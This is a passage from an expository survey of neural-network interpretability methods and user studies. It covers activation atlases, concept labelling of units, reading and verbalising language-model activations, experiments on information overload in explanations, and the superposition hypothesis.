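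Leaving out small activations adds little to the total squared error. Omitting an activation of 0.5 adds only 0.25, while replacing a 10 with a 9 adds 1. But if the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 4 per unit of the small activation and by 0.1 per unit of the large one, the small one contributes 2 to the score and the large one only 1. Six groups can therefore describe the activations well and still omit what decided the label. Olah and colleagues therefore recommend choosing which table to factorise based on the question. Factorising the contributions to the score shows what caused the present result, and factorising the gradients shows what would change it.

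Each photograph also needs its own set of groups, so a reader can't learn the six groups from one photograph and then recognise them in another.

### A map of a million activations

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map that covers many photographs at once. To draw an activation atlas for one layer of GoogLeNet, they:

1. ran a million random ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each;
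2. used a program called UMAP to turn each vector into a point on a flat map, with similar vectors close together;
3. laid a grid over the map;
4. averaged the vectors in each cell;
5. built an image for each average;
6. labelled each cell with the class whose score it raises most.

For the fifth step, Carter and colleagues changed the objective, because the plain dot product can give a high score to an image that excites one channel too strongly. Suppose the average vector is (3, 4). An image that produces (0, 10) has a dot product of 40, while one that produces (4.5, 6), in exactly the right proportions, reaches only 37.5. The new objective multiplies the dot product by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or by a power of it. The cosine is 0.8 for the first image and 1 for the second, so multiplying by it gives 32 and 37.5, and the second image now scores higher.

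In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads in one corner are followed by fur and legs, then bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Comparing atlases of different layers suggests how the network combines features. In the middle layer, sand and water are in separate cells that both support the class "sandbar", while a later layer has a cell that shows the two together.

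Carter and colleagues also used such maps to find a mistake in the network. They arranged the cells by how much more each supported "great white shark" than "grey whale". One cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". They suspected the network uses the same combination of channels for this stitching as for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

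They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five cases, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also pasted patches of random noise for comparison, since any patch hides part of the original object.

This test is better evidence than a convincing picture, because the network could have failed to behave as predicted from the map. But Carter and colleagues chose the patches themselves, and they say that not every comparison of classes reveals such a patch. The test shows that an atlas can lead to a correct and surprising prediction, but not how often readers' predictions would be correct.

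Averaging can create a vector that the layer never produces. If half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and the other half are (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), and the picture may show a mixture that no single photograph produced. Smaller cells make this less likely but add pictures to a map that Carter and colleagues already call a bit overwhelming at first glance. They also warn that a poor choice of cell size can hide important features.

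The flat map also distorts distances. A list of 512 activations is a point in 512-dimensional space, where 513 points can all be equally far from each other, compared with only three on a flat map. UMAP therefore has to separate some similar vectors, and a smooth path on the map, such as the one from water to beach to cliffs, may not be smooth in the layer. Other settings or another program can give a different map of the same activations.

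Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the vectors without first flattening them, which keeps each average close to real activations. They preferred the flat map because its pictures looked easier to interpret. Like the restriction on negative numbers, this choice was made by eye for the sake of readability.

An atlas also shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. It doesn't show how individual channels make up a combination, so it's little help in predicting the response to a new combination.

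### Matching units with concepts

A word takes up less space than a picture, and a program can search a list of words. But Olah and colleagues warn that words lose information. GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, and these channels seem to differ in the length and droop of the ears and in what surrounds them. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a way to measure how well a word fits a channel in 2017. *Learned Features* describes their method, Network Dissection. It uses 60,000 images in which people have marked more than 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The method finds the level that only 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations exceed, enlarges the channel's activation maps to the size of the images, and marks all pixels above that level. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that people labelled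 with a concept:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that the two areas share divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over all images. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 800 pixels are in both, the score is 800 / 3,200 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a low cutoff, since a channel and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels need to share only about 77. But the activation threshold also keeps scores low. If a concept covers 10 per cent of all pixels and a channel marks only 0.5 per cent, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept. A low score can therefore mean that the word is wrong or that the channel responds to only a small part of what the word covers.

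Even by this lenient standard, 193 of the 512 channels in a late layer of VGG, another image classifier, matched no concept. Another 91 all received the label "dog". A list of labels is easy to read, but it doesn't show how those 91 channels differ or what the 193 unmatched channels do.

Individual channels seem more likely to match concepts than arbitrary mixtures of channels. When Bau and colleagues replaced 256 channels with 256 weighted combinations that contained the same information, fewer of the combinations matched a concept. The network's performance stayed the same, so a layer can become harder for people to label without making the network perform worse.

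### Longer labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Later methods combine concepts into formulas. For example, a unit might respond to birds on land but not on water. If "water" is a label for whole scenes, "bird AND NOT water" covers the birds in all other scenes. Suppose the unit marks 1,000 pixels:

| Label | Pixels covered | Shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 2,000 | 900 | 0.43 |
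| bird AND NOT water | 1,200 | 850 | 0.63 |
| (bird AND NOT water) OR kite | 1,300 | 910 | 0.65 |

The first addition removes many birds to which the unit doesn't respond. The second raises the score slightly, but a reader has to decide whether the unit really responds to kites or a few kites happened to match.

This kind of improvement is partly automatic. A complete search for the best formula with up to three concepts also considers every shorter formula, so its best score can never be lower than theirs. Longer formulas also allow many more coincidental matches. With 1,000 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT, there are about nine billion ways to write a formula with three concepts. A higher score on the images used for the search is therefore weak evidence that the longer formula describes the unit better, and comparing the formulas on new images would be a fairer test.

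La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, limit their formulas to three concepts and keep only the five most promising candidates at each step of the search. Their main change is to replace the human labels with those of a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel a concept from any list the user supplies. They also divide each unit's activations into five ranges and find a formula for each range.

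La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 2,048 units of a network that classifies bird species, for which no suitable human labels were available. They compared their labels with those from a segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts, which were often general, such as "bird". For the highest range of activations, the segmentation model's labels covered 67 per cent of the area where the units were active, but the units were active in only 3 per cent of the area the labels covered. The figures for La Rosa and Gilpin's labels were 19 and 13 per cent. Their labels missed more of the activity but were much more specific, and their IoU score was higher, at 0.077 compared with 0.029.

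Another option was to use human-labelled photographs of things other than birds. This produced formulas with concepts such as "pool table" and "car" for a network trained only on birds. The formulas may describe how the units respond to these unfamiliar photographs, but they don't help explain how the network tells birds apart.

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate how many of the concepts in a formula appeared in the active areas (aligned), had the right level of detail (precise) and would help with the network's task (relevant). The scale ran from 1 for none to 5 for all:

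| Source of the labels | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for scenes: people | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Network for scenes: fixed list | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Network for scenes: user's list | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Network for birds: people, other photographs | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Network for birds: fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Network for birds: user's list | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

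The methods differ most clearly in relevance for the bird network. The fixed list did better on alignment there, probably because "bird" is almost never wrong in a photograph of a bird. But the participants rated the formulas and didn't predict any activations. All the methods were limited to three concepts, so the study doesn't show how long a formula can get before it becomes too hard to use.

The labels depend on who or what marks the images. For the highest activations of the scene network, human labels and the segmentation model led to the same concepts in only 56 per cent of cases. Some of the disagreement is trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same object. In other cases, neither list had a suitable concept. La Rosa and Gilpin let the user add missing concepts and search again, and adding "shop window" improved the score of one unit. They argue that this is safe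 because the search ignores any new concept that fits worse than the old ones. This prevents a user from forcing a favourite label onto a unit, but repeated additions make chance matches more likely.

### Reading words from a language model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by using a fixed table of weights to turn its last layer's activation vector into a score for every token. Applying the same table to an earlier layer's vector sometimes gives sensible words, but earlier layers may represent the same information differently.

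Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change in a layer's activation vector changes the last layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a table J for each layer. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply the model's usual table W:

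words = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The average is meant to separate this general tendency from the effect in one particular text. But if an activation makes a word more likely in some texts and less likely in others, the average may be near zero and hide both effects.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the words by changing the activations. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" part of the activations with the corresponding part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with such an unspoken step, the replacement produced the expected new answer in 70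 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" part changed the answer only because it already contained some of the number 8. They compared replacing the animal with replacing the number directly. Replacing the animal took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then uses it to find the number.

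These tests support individual words, but a few such words never reproduced more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The part they reproduce can still matter a great deal for some tasks and very little for others. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a question about a Spanish text, it named a French author instead of a Spanish one. But when they made the same change and asked it to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

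The list also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a statement that something else has eight legs. A concept that needs several tokens, such as "prompt injection", appears in pieces. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

### Asking another model to describe the activations

Whole sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations, which take the place of some words in the prompt. Training uses questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received. Researchers can check an answer against the text that the other model read, unless the question concerns something the text doesn't reveal.

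*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind, LatentQA, has difficulty generalising beyond its training, and that training activation oracles on more varied data reduces the problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates another concern, whether the answers represent the first model's knowledge. If the activations contain only "Eiffel Tower", the second model might add "Paris" from its own knowledge.

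In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model without needing known answers. One learns to describe an activation vector in English, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward for the description. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so accurate reconstruction has to stand in for a direct check (Anthropic, *natural language autoencoders*).

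The rebuilt vectors accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals, far more than the short lists of words reproduce. But the two percentages measure different things, because the lists have to reproduce the activation as a sum of a few fixed components, while the second model can use everything it has learned about which activations go with which texts.

The main weakness of the test is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of a false description that could work this way. When an input text mentions a dynasty, the description may claim that the text names a particular king. If the second model has learned to connect that king with activations about the dynasty, the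 false claim helps it rebuild the right vector.

Other findings support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system, developed by Chalnev, could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better than the descriptions for identifying the kind of text the activations came from. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system is trained, its reconstructions improve but its descriptions don't contain fewer false claims about the input.

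*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also cites an experiment in which another model's reconstructor could use the descriptions, though less accurately, so they are not just a private code between the two copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that false details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important conclusions by other methods.

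One of these checks again changes the activations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that the second line would end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the new ending appeared about half the time.

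The result shows that the edited content can influence the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld object to drawing stronger conclusions from such experiments. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of which answers would earn a reward, and the model's answers changed. They interpret this as a change in what the model believes about the reward, but the added difference might simply act like a new instruction in the prompt. Changing activations is still a more direct test of a description than reconstructing them. However, it requires a separate experiment for each claim, while reconstruction can score millions of descriptions automatically.

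## What happens when people are given too much detail

Groups, maps and words all shorten the description of a layer, on the assumption that people do worse when they have too much to look at. Most experiments that test this assumption study things much simpler than hidden layers, such as a formula for apartment prices or an agent that plays a small computer game. Applying their results to pictures of hidden units is therefore an inference.

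Discussions of information overload often treat three kinds of harm as one. People may fail to take in an explanation, so they can't use it to predict what the system will do. They may miss an error in the system's output because the explanation distracts or persuades them. They may also think they understand the system when they don't. One harm can occur without another. For example, a person who has memorised a pricing formula has taken it in, but may still accept an absurd price.

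### The same model with its formula shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before each one. The model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and its published predictions fit this formula:

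price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom therefore comes to $840,000. Another version also used the numbers of bedrooms, total rooms and days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers fitted the two versions to be about equally accurate, and chose apartments for which both gave the same rounded price, with one exception.

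Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Some participants also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. They practised on ten apartments, then worked through 12 new ones. People with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, and finally estimated the sale price themselves.

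The last two apartments had unusual layouts that led the model to predict prices that were far too high. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives $1,516,000 for it, compared with $816,000 for an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. A buyer is unlikely to pay another $700,000 for two more bathrooms in such a small space.

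| Model | Average error when guessing the model's prediction | Average error of own estimate, ordinary apartments | Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula shown | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, formula shown | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

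Seeing the two-feature formula reduced people's error in guessing the model's prediction by about a third. People who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors of the four groups. They could have calculated the prediction exactly from the formula, so they evidently failed to take it in or use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that this group did significantly worse than the other three combined. But those three include the group that saw the two-feature formula, which did very well, so the test doesn't establish whether showing the longer formula was worse than hiding it.

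This failure hardly affected people's estimates for ordinary apartments. The largest difference between the four groups was $16,000, or about 1 per cent of the average sale price. Having a model mattered much more, since people without one were wrong by $331,000 on average. Everyone would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

Showing people the formula did harm in the case of the three-bathroom apartment. The model predicted a price of $1.5 million after rounding. People who saw a formula lowered this by about $70,000 on average, while people who didn't see one lowered it by about $195,000 (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected the opposite. This apartment has no true price, so calling the result a missed error means assuming that the model's price was much too high, which seems safe.

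The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula gives $1,190,000. Again, people who saw a formula made larger errors than those who didn't. However, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, so the evidence from this apartment is less clear.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were very similar. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, the average estimates were $146,000 and $136,000 with a formula and $132,000 and $122,000 without one.

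### Whether overload explains the missed errors

In the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw the model. They then saw its predictions, with or without the formula, and revised their estimates. This time, showing the formula did not significantly change how much people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.85).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the harm disappeared. The first is visual overload, where details on the screen draw attention away from the odd layout. People who had already estimated the price without the model had probably noticed the layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who understood the formula had guessed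 a high number for the three-bathroom apartment. In the third, they were looking at their earlier estimate instead.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a warning in red telling them to take into account the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model priced the two apartments at about $1.5 million and $1.1 million.

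| Average estimate | Formula shown | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, again, people who saw the formula corrected the price less, even though they had made no guess to anchor them. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment, and for the smaller one it shrank to $50,000, which was not statistically significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that overload had probably kept people from noticing the layout, and that the warning drew their attention back to it.

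But the formula in this experiment contained only two features. And in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment more, on average, than people who saw the two-feature formula. If overload were the main cause, the longer formula should have done more harm.

Another possible explanation is that people adopt a formula they understand. In a small additional experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments made first estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had internalised the formula's numbers. Someone who has learned that a bathroom adds $350,000 may not be surprised by a very high price for a three-bathroom apartment. A warning would help such a person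 too, because it gives a reason to doubt the rule.

None of the experiments recorded where people looked or how they reasoned, so we can't tell from them which of these explanations is right. Overload is a convincing explanation for why people failed to use the eight-feature formula, but a doubtful one for why they missed errors. If people miss errors because they have adopted the formula, shortening it won't prevent this and may make the formula easier to adopt.

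The pricing formula resembles a single hidden unit, which also computes a weighted sum. But a channel in the ResNet layer has 2,304 weights, and people struggled with eight. They are very unlikely to be able to use the channel's weights directly, though we can't infer from this how many pictures they could use instead.

### Every explanation of a game-playing agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied how people understood an agent, a program that had learned to play a simple strategy game by trial and error. At each decision point, the agent had to attack something in one of four quarters of the map. It estimated the future score for each choice and took the one with the highest estimate.

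The agent calculated six estimates for each choice, such as the points it would gain by destroying an enemy fort and the points it would lose by damaging a friendly one, and added them to get a total. If one attack was expected to gain 100 points for destroying an enemy and lose 30 for damaging a friend, its total would be 70, and the agent would prefer it to an attack expected to gain 40 points without any loss. One type of explanation showed the six estimates as bars.

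The other type was the saliency map, which highlights the objects on which an estimate depends. To make these maps, Anderson and colleagues changed five properties one at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the estimate changed. With four choices and six estimates for each, a single decision could involve 24 bars and up to 120 maps.

They divided 124 people without training in AI into four groups, which saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

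People who saw both the bars and the maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues report that only the combination produced a significant improvement. The two types of explanation seemed to help with different things. The agent mistakenly predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps.

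At three of the 14 decision points, however, people with the full set of explanations made the worst predictions and people without explanations made the best. At one of these points, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with the full set considered the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and predicted the wrong target. Another complained that it was confusing to work out the main factor from the maps and bars.

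Three decision points are weak evidence, because Anderson and colleagues picked them out after seeing the results. If the order of the four groups were random at each point, this pattern would appear at about one of the 14 points on average, and at three or more in about one experiment in ten. The experiment therefore suggests that too much explanation can make predictions worse, but the result is quite possibly due to chance.

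The evidence about time is more consistent. At every decision point, having both the maps and the bars slowed people down by more than the sum of their separate delays. For example, if the maps alone added one minute to a two-minute decision and the bars alone added two, people with both would take more than five minutes. This group, one of four, also accounted for 17 of the 27 times that someone ran out of time.

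People probably spent some of the extra time combining the two types of explanation, which may have been useful. At one difficult point, everyone who had seen only the bars made the wrong prediction. Some people with the full set got cases like this right, and their comments suggest that they combined the bars with what the maps showed about health. But at four other points, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right, so most of them needed no help. The right amount of detail depended on the decision, even for the same agent and the same kind of reader.

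### Fuller explanations that improved understanding

An earlier experiment was more favourable to detail. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied how faithful an explanation was (its "soundness") separately from how complete it was. They built a music recommender that found 15 listeners with similar tastes and used their favourites to select artists. It then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on properties such as loudness and tempo.

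Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had paper explanations in one of four versions:

| Version | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete | four of the 100 real trees | 15 | yes |
| Medium on both | one simplified tree | 10 | no |
| Faithful but incomplete | four of the 100 real trees | 5 | no |
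| Simplified but complete | one test on one property | 15 | yes |

After each song, a researcher asked why the system had recommended it. The final score, on a scale from 0 to 10, depended on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

Three of the four highest scores came from people with the faithful and complete version, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the faithful and complete version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. People with either of the two complete versions named more of the properties that the system used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6, compared with 6.3).

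Faithful detail was much less useful without the overview. People with the faithful but incomplete version had some of the lowest scores. People who saw the real trees expressed more than twice as many doubts and questions as the others (7.0 compared with 3.3). Even when they had the overview, they seemed to concentrate on the trees and neglect the rest. One complicated sheet seems to have overloaded them, though the overview could partly offset this.

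Simplifying too much also caused problems. The three people who trusted their explanations least all had the simplified but complete version. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. That person was right to be suspicious, because the real system used several properties.

With only four or five people in each group, the study can't show that these differences are reliable, and Kulesza and colleagues present it as qualitative. The scoring may also favour fuller explanations, since people who have seen more parts of a system have more correct things to say about it. Participants probably also read more carefully than they would at home, because a researcher was asking them about every song.

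Even the most complete version showed only four of the system's 100 trees and summarised the rest as a vote. The study therefore supports explaining every stage of a process, but not showing every number in it. For an image classifier, this might mean describing what each layer contributes instead of showing every channel in one layer.

Kulesza and colleagues' results also conflict less with the later experiments than they seem to. They judged people by their descriptions, and Anderson and colleagues also found that the fullest explanations led to the best descriptions. The problems appeared when people had to predict a particular decision or correct a wrong price, which Kulesza and colleagues didn't ask their participants to do.

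### Counting what a reader has to remember

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task requires. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate the load of an explanation before showing it to anyone. They worked with models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, so an explanation can consist of one line graph per feature. A graph might show how a predicted price changes with the age of a house.

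They count the load in visual chunks, the pieces into which a reader divides a graph. Research on reading graphs had found that people take longer when a line changes direction more often. A curved line therefore counts as one chunk plus one for each peak or valley. A line that rises, falls and rises again has one peak and one valley, which makes three chunks. A feature with a straight-line effect can also appear as a single bar, which may be easier to read. The total load is proportional to

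N + αL + βB

Here N is the number of chunks in all the curved lines, L is the number of straight lines, and B is the number of bars. The factors α and β are the weights of a straight line and a bar relative to a chunk of a curve. Abdul and colleagues estimated them from the time people needed to read and memorise the graphs.

If β were 0.5, an explanation with a three-chunk curve, a four-chunk curve and six bars would have a load of 3 + 4 + (0.5 × 6) = 10. Smoothing the second curve to two chunks and removing two bars would reduce the load to 3 + 2 + (0.5 × 4) = 7.

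The method simplifies the model in the same way. It fits the curves to the data by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ (actual value − prediction)² + λ Σ ∫ f″(t)² dt

The first term measures the errors and the second measures how sharply the curves f bend. A larger λ makes the curves smoother but usually increases the errors. The method also replaces some curves with straight lines and removes some features where this reduces accuracy only slightly.

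Abdul and colleagues tested the approach on four datasets and then with 398 people. They report that, compared with a full set of curves and with a simple bar chart, the resulting explanations can lower the load without losing accuracy, or improve accuracy without raising the load. This is possible because features differ in how much a curve adds. One complicated curve may be worth the effort if it replaces several less useful bars.

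A feature left out of the explanation adds nothing to the counted load, even if the reader spends effort wondering why it is missing. The count also covers reading and remembering, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed errors to distraction on the screen, which they explicitly distinguish from load on memory. An explanation with fewer chunks might be easier to learn and still leave people just as likely to miss an error.

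Nobody can count the chunks in a synthetic image in this way. A picture of fur may be a single chunk for a person who recognises it, but a confusing collection of lines for someone who doesn't. Pictures are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of load if some are much harder to interpret than others.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A clear explanation can also leave people with false beliefs. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 200 people. The study used simple models whose workings are fully visible, so the explanations were faithful and any misunderstanding came from the reader. The four types of explanation were the structure of the whole model, a map of which inputs lead to which result, a ranking of features by importance, and a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to the input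 that would alter the result.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained and one about something it didn't, and rated their confidence. A ranking might show, for example, that income is the most important feature in a model that approves loans. That doesn't mean a higher income would have changed the decision for a particular applicant, though a reader could easily think so.

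Of the four types of explanation, people understood the rankings and the maps best, but were also most likely to over-interpret them. Confident people were more often right about the information an explanation did contain, but people who over-interpreted an explanation were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

Each explanation had only one statement of each type, so some of the difference between the four types may come from how tempting a particular statement was. But the general finding fits Colin and colleagues' study of vision transformers, in which people were most confident about the model whose features they located worst.

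Fuller explanations don't necessarily prevent this. In the music experiment, every participant had a complete list of the properties that the recommender could use. Yet Kulesza and colleagues found that each of them at some point assumed that the recommender used a property that wasn't on the list, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person asked about song lyrics after reading the list several times.

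In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the false feeling of understanding was most common with the explanations that were easiest to understand, so too much detail is not its only cause. This is a particular risk for pictures of hidden units, which don't show what else activates a unit or whether the unit influenced a decision. Making a picture clearer doesn't add this information, and may make readers less likely to notice that it is missing.

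### Revealing detail in stages

A system can limit detail without discarding it by showing a short explanation first and the rest on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it. Anderson and colleagues recommend explanations on demand because people needed no help at some decision points and a lot at others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with the reasons for one recommendation and letting people move from there to an overview of the system.

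These proposals are based on the experiments, which didn't test them directly. The music study gives a reason to doubt them. Its participants constantly used the explanation of the individual song but seldom looked at the general overview in front of them. Half of those who did refer to the overview then described the recommendation process correctly, a better rate than for any other sheet. If people neglect a helpful page that is already on the table, many may not click a button to open it. People who wrongly believe they understand the system have even less reason to ask for more.

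Another option is to have people form their own judgement before they see the model. The third apartment experiment did this, and showing the formula no longer had a detectable effect on missed errors. But the experiment also removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so the change in order may not be the only cause.

The warning about unusual apartments has the best experimental support, and readers don't have to ask for it. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the warning lowered the average estimate of people who saw the formula by $160,000, while hiding the formula without a warning lowered the average estimate by only $110,000. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, but in practice a second model would have to find them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. A similar warning for pictures of hidden units could mark photographs that activate a unit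 strongly but look nothing like its picture.

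## Sparse explanations that use few features

Showing a short explanation first and the rest on request still requires a way to make the short one. A sparse explanation includes only a few factors. One way to make one is to keep the largest contributions to a result and drop the others. Another is to look for a new vocabulary in which a few terms are enough.

### Keeping the largest contributions

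*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of any classifier with a short list of factors. If a program has rated a film review as positive, LIME proceeds as follows:

1. Make many copies of the review, each with some words missing.
2. Run every copy through the program.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Choose at most K words and fit a weighted sum of them to the program's outputs.

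The explanation consists of the K words and their weights. It describes the program only for texts close to the original, so the same word may have a different effect in another review.

No rule determines K. *LEMON* (2021), a similar method for programs that decide whether two records describe the same thing, uses K = 5 because five seemed a reasonable number for users. In a test on product listings, the explanations were about as faithful with three factors as with more, but with very few factors they no longer captured the program's behaviour.

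Explaining a score by its K largest contributions works for a small K only if those few contributions make up most of the total. Suppose three words add 3, 2 and 1 to a score and 40 others add 0.1 each. The total is 10, but the three largest contributions add up to only 6.

The same problem arises in hidden layers, where many units often respond together. If a layer has two units with activations (1.2, 1.6), keeping only the larger one gives (0, 1.6). This loses 36 per cent of the total squared activation (1.44 out of 4). But a vocabulary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) describes the vector exactly with one term, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

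### Why a unit can respond to unrelated things

A new vocabulary may also help with polysemantic units, such as the one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The most common explanation for such units is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector x is then a sum

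x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is the direction of a feature, each a is the strength of that feature in the input, and most strengths are zero.

For example, a layer with two units might represent cats by (1, 0), foxes by (0, 1) and cars by (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to both cats and cars, although they are unrelated. If the car feature has a strength of 2, the activations are (1.2, 1.6).

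A photograph with a cat at strength 1.2 and a fox at strength 1.6 gives exactly the same activations as the one with a car, so the vector alone doesn't determine which features are present. Someone who assumes as few features as possible will conclude that the photograph shows a car, which is usually right if cats and foxes rarely appear together. Real layers have hundreds of units, so many directions can be almost perpendicular, which makes them harder to confuse.

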